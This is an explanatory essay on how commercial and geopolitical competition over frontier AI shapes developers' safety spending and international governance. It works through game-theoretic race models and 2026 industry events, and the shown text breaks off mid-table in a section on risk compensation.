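# How Competition Between Companies and Between States Affects AI Risk-Taking and Common-Benefit Governance

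## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached. They compete for customers, capital and staff, while governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete for the economic and military strength they expect AI to bring. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, argue that this competition leads companies and governments to accept larger dangers and to neglect measures that would benefit everyone. These are two separate claims, though people usually state them as one, and evidence for one does little to establish the other.

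One proposition is that a developer or a state with rivals close behind accepts a higher chance of serious harm than it would if it were alone. It does so by cutting its safety effort, meaning the time, money, computing power or speed that it gives up to lower that chance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write cautiously in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful rival, and that countries may face a similar trade-off, particularly if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. Because the proposition compares a developer with the same developer without rivals, it could hold even if a company's safety spending rose every year, as long as that spending would have risen faster without the pressure. This makes the proposition hard to test, since nobody can observe how OpenAI would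 behave if it had no rivals such as Anthropic.

The other proposition is that competition crowds out governance that would serve everyone. Rules, institutions and spending of this kind shrink or never appear because each party judges them by how they affect its position against its rivals.

The claim that competition makes developers more reckless could be true even if the claim that it crowds out common governance is false, and vice versa. Suppose that developers cut their testing to beat each other to market, and the resulting accidents frighten a legislature into creating a well-funded inspectorate. Common governance would then have grown because developers became more reckless. Or suppose that every developer tests its own models thoroughly, because customers leave and courts award damages when a product fails. The same companies might still lobby against a law that would bind them but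 not their foreign competitors, and their governments might refuse a treaty for the same reason. Someone who accepts only the claim about recklessness can propose regulation as a remedy, but someone who also believes in crowding out has to explain how the regulation would be adopted despite the competition that blocks it.

### Externalities, public goods and races

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who had no say in it, such as smoke from a factory. In an AI example from Bengio and colleagues, a system makes it easy to produce intimate images of people without their consent, and the victims, not the developer, suffer the psychological and social harm. Companies have least reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace. Similarly, a developer that skips a month of testing gets all the benefit of the time saved but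 bears only part of the added danger. The hazard externality is the rest of that danger, which the developer does not count because it falls on others, sometimes in other countries.

A company with no rivals would also ignore the hazard externality, so the externality cannot by itself show that competition does harm. Rivals add a reason to hurry. A race is a contest in which being ahead of rivals is worth more than being equally capable but later. Competition for a patent is a race, because the second inventor of the same device usually gets nothing. Much other competition is not, and a bakery that opens a year after its neighbour may do just as well. The contest motive is the gain from speed that comes only from overtaking rivals or staying ahead of them. A developer that hurries because an earlier medicine would save more lives has a different reason for speed.

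A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. If one company publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, its rivals can use it for free, and preventing a catastrophe also protects those who did nothing to prevent it. Markets tend to supply too little of these goods even when competitive pressure is low, and crowding out would make the shortage worse.

Fear can make states hurry to develop AI. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions and arm in turn, and all of them may end up less safe. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and attack has the advantage over defence. An AI system that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because the same discovery helps a defender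 repair the flaw and an attacker exploit it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this rivalry as a formula. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. If the coefficient is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the security of the country that paused falls to −2. If both advance to 12, each still has a security of 0, but they have done less safety work along the way if such work slows capability, as the paper assumes. The paper concludes that rivals drive safety down to the lowest workable level. Much of that conclusion comes from the formula itself, which leaves out the danger of an AI catastrophe.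 A government that feared catastrophe as much as defeat would calculate its interests differently.

### Two developers and two choices

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the structure easier to see. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or reckless without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each result is for each party, all things considered.

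| | B is careful | B is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A is reckless** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from being reckless. If B is reckless, A gets 1 from being careful and 2 from being reckless. A therefore does better by being reckless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 2 although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

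Being reckless earns A exactly one point more whether A is certain that B will be careful, certain that B will be reckless, or has no idea, so trusting B does not change A's best choice. Changing the payoffs would. A common rule, meaning one limit or requirement that binds every competitor at the same time, could do this if the penalty for breaking it were more than one point, because being careful would then score higher whatever the other side did.

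The payoff for being reckless while the other side is careful might be 2.5 instead of 4, either because the reckless winner runs a real chance of ruining itself along with everyone else or because arriving first is worth less than people thought. If the other numbers stay the same, A now does better by being careful when B is careful (3 against 2.5), but still does better by being reckless when B is reckless (2 against 1). This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful. Mutual care and mutual recklessness can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

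If p is the probability that B will be careful, A gets 3p + 1(1 − p) on average from being careful and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from being reckless. Care is therefore the better choice for A when p is above two-thirds. An inspector who could show A what B was doing might change the outcome without punishing anyone, whereas inspection without punishment would have been useless in the original game. This works only if both sides see the payoffs this way. If B still stands to get 4 by being reckless while A is careful, B will be reckless, and A, knowing this, will be reckless too.

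The payoffs are invented numbers, and the dispute over AI is largely about which numbers are closest to the truth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that its rewards may be smaller than its supporters believe, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The paper also cautions readers to rely only on the order of the numbers in its table. The order is enough for a prisoner's dilemma, but the sizes also matter in an assurance game. With 2.9 in place of 2.5, for example, A would have to be about 91 per cent sure that B would take care before taking care made sense for A.

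It is also possible that no dilemma exists. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each in a single round and two safe players get 1 each, so in that round both do better if both are unsafe. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The dilemma appears only when risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks the true risk is well below that kind of threshold will see ordinary competition rather than a dilemma.

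### Who competes at the end of 2026, and for what

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The Indian broadcaster NDTV lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi among the leading Chinese developers. It cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and puts the American total for that month at 10 to 12 or more, including variants. These counts give some indication of the pace of releases but don't measure how careful the companies are.

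Two governments stand behind the companies. NDTV reports that President Trump has told American developers they must not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) also says that nations have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, though it credits commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Competition between companies and competition between states can occur separately. In the role-playing exercises reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), companies could race among themselves when governments did not intervene, and states competed directly in a large minority of games, often after one had moved to nationalise development.

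Revenue is the most visible prize for the companies. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Since late 2025 the company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes even if its business does badly. A company in that position has strong reasons not to release new models late. But the 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much revenue a delay would lose, because many customers move from a company's old model to its new one.

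Companies also compete for investment and skilled staff. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of its recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, so competition for staff need not reward haste. The payoffs also include more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public benefit. The rivals also have financial ties to one another. Google owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for more computing power.

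Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The distance between the first party and the next, in months or in capability, is called the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. Without an agreed target, the leader has no obvious point at which to slow down.

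### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning predates AI. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and writers on the nuclear arms race soon took it up. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin published *The Tragedy of the Commons*, about herders on a shared pasture. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herds grow until the pasture fails. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that this outcome is not inevitable by documenting communities that had managed shared pastures and fisheries for generations under their own rules. Around 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in a model where competitors give up safety for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall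 Clause* (2021) later summarised their model. *To regulate or not* (2019) used evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population, to study developers who take safety precautions alongside others who skip them and move faster. By 2026 people at the AI companies were making the argument too. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards one after another to avoid a disadvantage, "very real", and hopes to counter it with a race to the top, in which they raise them.

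### What divides the positions

Three groups of critics reject all or part of the claim, and they would put different numbers in the table. The first thinks the race has to be won, and that being careful while a hostile rival is reckless is worth far less than 1. The second believes competition can improve safety and expects customers, staff and courts to punish recklessness, which would lower the 4. The third says that talk of a race helps to create it, with the parties acting as if the number were 4 because everyone around them says it is.

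Much of the disagreement is about what developers do under pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October filing to mean that it would not unilaterally undertake pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. One company's conduct over a few weeks is limited evidence, so a second question is what comparable cases show, including experiments with racing games and other industries in which speed and safety have conflicted.

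The remaining question is whether other parties would match one party's restraint. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. After he first called for a slowdown, in September, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), which attributed the proposal to an ulterior motive of "maintaining market dominance".

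## The case that rivalry makes companies trade safety for speed

A developer with a long lead can test a model for months and still be first, but one that is barely ahead may lose its lead in a few weeks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, which economists who write about AI races still use as a reference point.

### A model of lead and enmity

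Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish.

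In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. When enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Finishing early brings no reward except the win, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. All the danger in the model therefore comes from competition by assumption, and the model can only show what makes that danger larger or smaller.

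Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ and has chosen safety s. If the second team holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the second team s(1 − e). To win instead, the second team has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

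s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It would lose first place if it went above Δ/e, and going lower would only add danger.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can be 0.2 safer than the second team and still tie. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The second team then gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

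The formula also implies, implausibly, that safety falls to zero when two teams are exactly level, even if enmity is only 0.01. This happens because the smallest advantage in score decides the race. In practice, a company that releases a slightly weaker product usually keeps many of its customers. Later models soften this winner-takes-all rule.

### More teams and more information

To study the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. With a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

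| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

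Information is dangerous for a different reason. A team that knows a rival is just behind can be sure that a cut in safety matters, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position has only the average chance that the cut will decide the race to go on, and that chance may be small. Developers in 2026 are probably closest to the bottom row, since they can test each other's released models, though they know less about unreleased ones.

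Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With a maximum capability of 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. If skill counts for little and enmity is low, disaster can be less likely when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own.

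### Why companies might race towards an outcome they expect to be bad

Companies have to divide a limited supply of chips, staff and money between making AI more capable and making it safer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) build their model around this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In the model, resources devoted to speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while resources devoted to safety lower the chance of "doom" but slow the firm down.

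In this model, if the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm spends a larger proportion on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Holding the total constant isolates the effect of competition, because a new competitor normally brings new money and chips, which could raise the danger even if firms' behavior didn't change.

The model also has a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect to lose by succeeding. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

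An example with invented numbers shows how racing can be rational. Suppose that a firm values a safe win at 100 and doom at −300, and that whoever builds AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is certain to build it, staying out is worth −90, because the firm faces the same risk of doom with no chance of winning. The firm therefore races. If the chance of doom were below 25 per cent, winning would have a positive value. If more firms joining the race raised the chance of doom above that level, a race that its members hoped to win could become one they would all prefer to call off.

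The loss from doom appears on both sides of the firm's comparison, so it cancels out and leaves only the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this cancellation as the main feature of the AGI race. But the loss cancels only if the rival would build AGI anyway and be just as dangerous. In the example, if the rival had only a one-in-five chance of building AGI on its own, staying out would be worth −18, slightly better than winning. A company that says it has to race because others will is therefore relying on a prediction about them.

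This reasoning may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it. It also gives a company a selfish reason to support regulation, since a common rule would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the Harris article, which also reports that the effect of limiting computing power depends on the number of firms. When there are few, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can spend on both safety and speed. Above the critical size, extra resources make doom more likely. A government that restricted chips without knowing whether its industry was above or below that size could increase the danger.

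### Two rivals can be worse than five

The number of competitors has a different effect when any one of them can cause the disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, studies developers who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer, so a more careful one weakens its own technology without making the world safer. In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, and the one that values winning most determines the level of recklessness.

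Adding a second competitor greatly increases the danger, because a single developer has no one to beat. Further competitors then reduce the danger, as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. When a developer has many rivals, loosening its restrictions a little is less likely to put it ahead of all of them, but its own loss in a catastrophe is just as large.

How much the danger falls with more developers depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. When a product that is 10 per cent stronger gives its developer odds of about 1.3 to 1 of beating a single rival, the formula gives a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe with two developers and 4.5 per cent with five. When the same advantage gives odds of about 17 to 1, the chances are 42 and 32 per cent. These figures are for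 the safest possible equilibria. There is also an equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions, since no developer can then make anyone safer by being careful alone.

Armstrong and colleagues got a different result about additional teams partly because only the winner's AI could do harm in their model. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a two-player game in which the loser's AI can also cause doom. A player that enters the race then adds danger even if it loses, and when the danger is great enough, both players pausing can become the only equilibrium. A merger that took the field from five developers to two would look helpful in one model and harmful in another, so economic theory alone does not settle how many developers there should be.

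### Separating the contest from the hazard externality

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers hurry only because of the contest motive. Real developers also have less reason to slow down because of the hazard externality. Gan (2026) tries to measure the two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

The three developers in Gan's model go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on research into new capabilities. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, so it is exposed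 to danger for longer. With Gan's main set of numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

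Gan then asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. The answer is a threshold with two parts:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the cost of waiting a month (0.25 per cent), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of industry value (0.5). Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together, so no developer's chance of winning the prize changes and the industry takes all the danger into account. It accepts a month of delay even if that cuts the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly danger rates, by only 0.25 per cent.

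Without a common rule, each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. This triples the threshold to 0.75 per cent, even if there is no contest. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. The total is about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the threshold under the common rule. Gan reports these results:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
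|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality, contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule nearly halts capability research for almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent. Most of the safety gain in the table therefore comes from a delay much longer than Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run in 2026.

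The common rule is also best only for the developers. It maximises their combined payoff, which excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit to customers of earlier progress. The hazard externality in the table likewise covers only the danger that developers impose on each other. A rule designed for the public might be stricter or looser.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

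The chance of catastrophe is about 69 percentage points lower under the common rule than under racing. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total reduction. In this order, the hazard externality seems to explain very little.

Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the contest next lowers it by the remaining 27 points, only 39 per cent of the total fall. The order matters this much because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger treats every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, as if it were three times as large. Once developers count all the danger their own research adds, the contest's part of the threshold shrinks from 7.5 to 2.5 per cent. Neither order is the correct one. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65 per cent,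 but this is a convention for dividing up a joint effect.

The policy question is easier than the question of blame, since removing either cause would greatly reduce the danger in this example. However, making developers pay for the damage they might cause to others would still leave a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe, so liability law would not remove the need to deal with competition between them.

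### Assumptions that drive the numbers

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies are parts of a scenario, not estimates. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, offers these figures "for the sake of example". The project, a forecasting group, says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. In the same example, a system of outside risk assessments might reduce the danger to about 40 per cent, and Gan uses this figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

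Gan also assumes that racing developers devote half of their computing power to capability research, then calculates how decisive the contest must be to produce that result. The model therefore cannot show that companies will race this fast, or that the contest causes them to. It does show that, under these assumptions, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such a speed. If the contest were half as decisive, developers would use 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as decisive, they would use the maximum of 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 per cent. We would learn more from measuring how much a head start is worth than from refining most of the other inputs.

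The result fails under other assumptions. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes half of computing power an equilibrium, because going faster reduces exposure to danger by too much. The same is true if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because impatience and the hazard externality alone then push developers beyond 50 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed, for which the danger should be higher, but many researchers may still hold views under which the main calculation fails.

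If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest's average share of that reduction is 44 per cent, down from 65. The results depend even more on the assumption that time brings safety. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the danger, so competing developers would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. Someone who thinks safety research needs more capable models to study would have reason to doubt the value Gan assigns to early delay.

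### More developers, open publication and restraint by one

In Gan's main calculation, two developers spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With four or five developers, that share reaches its 95 per cent limit and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent. Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, each may go more slowly, but the total danger still rises with each developer added, from one to five. This result agrees more with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than with Polborn's earlier paper.

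If every developer immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, all of them would advance together and none could get ahead, so both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear. One developer's research would move the shared frontier a third as far as the same effort by all three, and it would change the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore face the same trade-off as the whole industry and would choose the pace of the common rule.

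In practice, publication is unlikely to come close to this. Even a short delay before publishing gives a developer a head start, and any research it keeps private restores a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. A company that currently publishes little would also have to give up an advantage before it could be sure the others were doing the same.

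If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the limit. That is still a large reduction for one company to achieve, if the scenario is right. But a small slowdown could make rivals speed up. With three developers, rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps without winning. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that amount in the main calculation, so rivals there do not respond to a small slowdown.

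Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to the Harris article, rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to safety. In Gan's model, each developer chooses one speed for the whole period, so unlike the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers cannot reward or punish each other along the way.

Better safety work also reduces risk much less without a limit on speed. When every developer has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing developers raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if a common rule also limits their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which includes audits but no speed limit, not to slow the race.

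### The prize, the cost of safety and beliefs about the danger

All these models depend on a prize for being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first party to reach AGI gains decisive military, political and economic dominance. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), this would be wrong if several developers succeeded within a short time, or if rivals obtained the technology through espionage or discovered it themselves. The leads of a few months that Amodei describes make such an outcome plausible, unless self-improving AI can turn a short lead into a permanent advantage.

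*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the leaders of AI companies appear to sincerely believe that the winner will decide humanity's future, and that this belief drives their competition whether or not it is true. Even without this belief, an ordinary commercial prize could cause a race. Polborn shows that when a small technical advantage almost guarantees victory, developers can be extremely reckless over a prize that is trivial compared with the possible loss. The value of the prize may therefore matter less than how easily a slightly better product can take the whole market.

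The models also assume that making AI safer slows its development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* assumes a similar trade-off between safety and performance. This is convincing for a long evaluation that delays a release, but less so for work that stops an AI system from inventing facts or deleting a customer's files, because customers pay for reliability.

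The insurance paper argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, since safety and product quality are hard to separate. It finds neglect in research on rare catastrophes, which customers would not notice in the product, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If the model by Armstrong and colleagues were changed so that better reliability won back half of the score lost to a precaution, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 would allow safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Competition would still do harm, but much less. The case for a harmful race is therefore strongest for precautions that protect the public without improving the product.

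Finally, the developers in these models know how likely a disaster is, whereas real developers have to estimate it and may be badly wrong. Polborn gives the example of the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel. The bomb's designers had treated one ingredient, lithium-7, as almost inert, so it released two and a half times as much energy as they had calculated. Companies that overestimate the danger from AI may already be more careful than the models predict, while companies that underestimate it may be reckless even without rivals.

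Competition makes disagreement about the danger more harmful. A developer that sees little risk will loosen its restrictions, just as one that cares unusually strongly about winning would, and in Polborn's model the others then do better by matching it. An industry could therefore end up with the precautions of its most optimistic member, even if its companies' average estimate of the risk was correct.

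## The case that rivalry between states raises the danger further

A legislature can stop companies in its territory from undercutting each other on safety by passing a law that binds them all. Governments have no legislature above them, so a common rule applies to a state only if it agrees, and it can usually withdraw later. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that an early attempt to put nuclear technology under United Nations control, the Baruch Plan, failed, although states eventually agreed on test bans and non-proliferation.

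An agreement can also hold without an enforcer if every party gains by keeping it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact reduces the danger only in some circumstances, so it protects less reliably than a law.

### What differs when states compete

States keep more secrets than companies do, because a company has to release its product to earn money from it, whereas an army can use a system in secret for years. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) warned in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that AI research, which scientists had mostly shared openly, could become more secretive as governments came to see its value.

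Military use creates dangers that commercial competition does not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that some states might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A state can also bomb or sabotage a rival's data centres.

Defeat can also matter more to a state than to a company. A company that loses a race may sell its older products or merge with the winner, but a government may expect defeat to end its independence. The triple-risk paper quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this fear to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. States also compete for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance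 Research* (2025) cites work that finds this motive in the Space Race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

These pressures depend on who the rival is. Britain would be unlikely to take large risks to build a weapon before the United States did. The case that rivalry adds danger is therefore strongest for states that are hostile to each other, such as the United States and Russia, and weaker for allies that compete over industry.

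### When the state that is behind will gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when a state would deploy a technology before knowing how to use it safely. In the model, two states compete for a strategic advantage that goes to the first to deploy the technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy or wait.

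A state that deploys must choose how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but it is also the one the state understands least, and so the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Waiting therefore makes deployment safer but gives the rival time to win.

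Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. Enmity, e, lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified case shows why the laggard might gamble. Suppose winning is worth 0, disaster −1 and losing −e, and the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and then losing. Waiting is worth −e, while deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, so the laggard gambles if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2 per cent and the risk of disaster were unchanged, e would have to be above 0.83. A state that considered defeat as bad as disaster (e = 1) would gamble on any chance of winning.

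The most dangerous competitor in the full model is therefore a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. A level race can then be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up before taking more risks, so a level race is more dangerous.

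In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead reduced the danger because a leader that knew its rivals' capabilities always won. Stafford and colleagues instead give the laggard a real chance of deploying first, which seems closer to how research and war work. People behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the players who trailed chose the unsafe option more often.

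Stafford and colleagues are wary of using the model to argue that other countries should help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. An outsider would have to judge correctly how hostile and how capable the laggard was, and mistimed help could turn a weak state that had given up into a capable one that gambled. Reducing enmity is a better policy in the model because it never increases the risk of disaster, whereas most other changes can raise or lower it.

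### Whether better safety techniques lower the total risk

Safety research makes each use of a technology less dangerous, but it can also persuade states to use the technology earlier. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They illustrate it with an example in which enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. A state that deploys a version one step below its best has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Working through the example for different levels of risk from the most powerful version gives these results:

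| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
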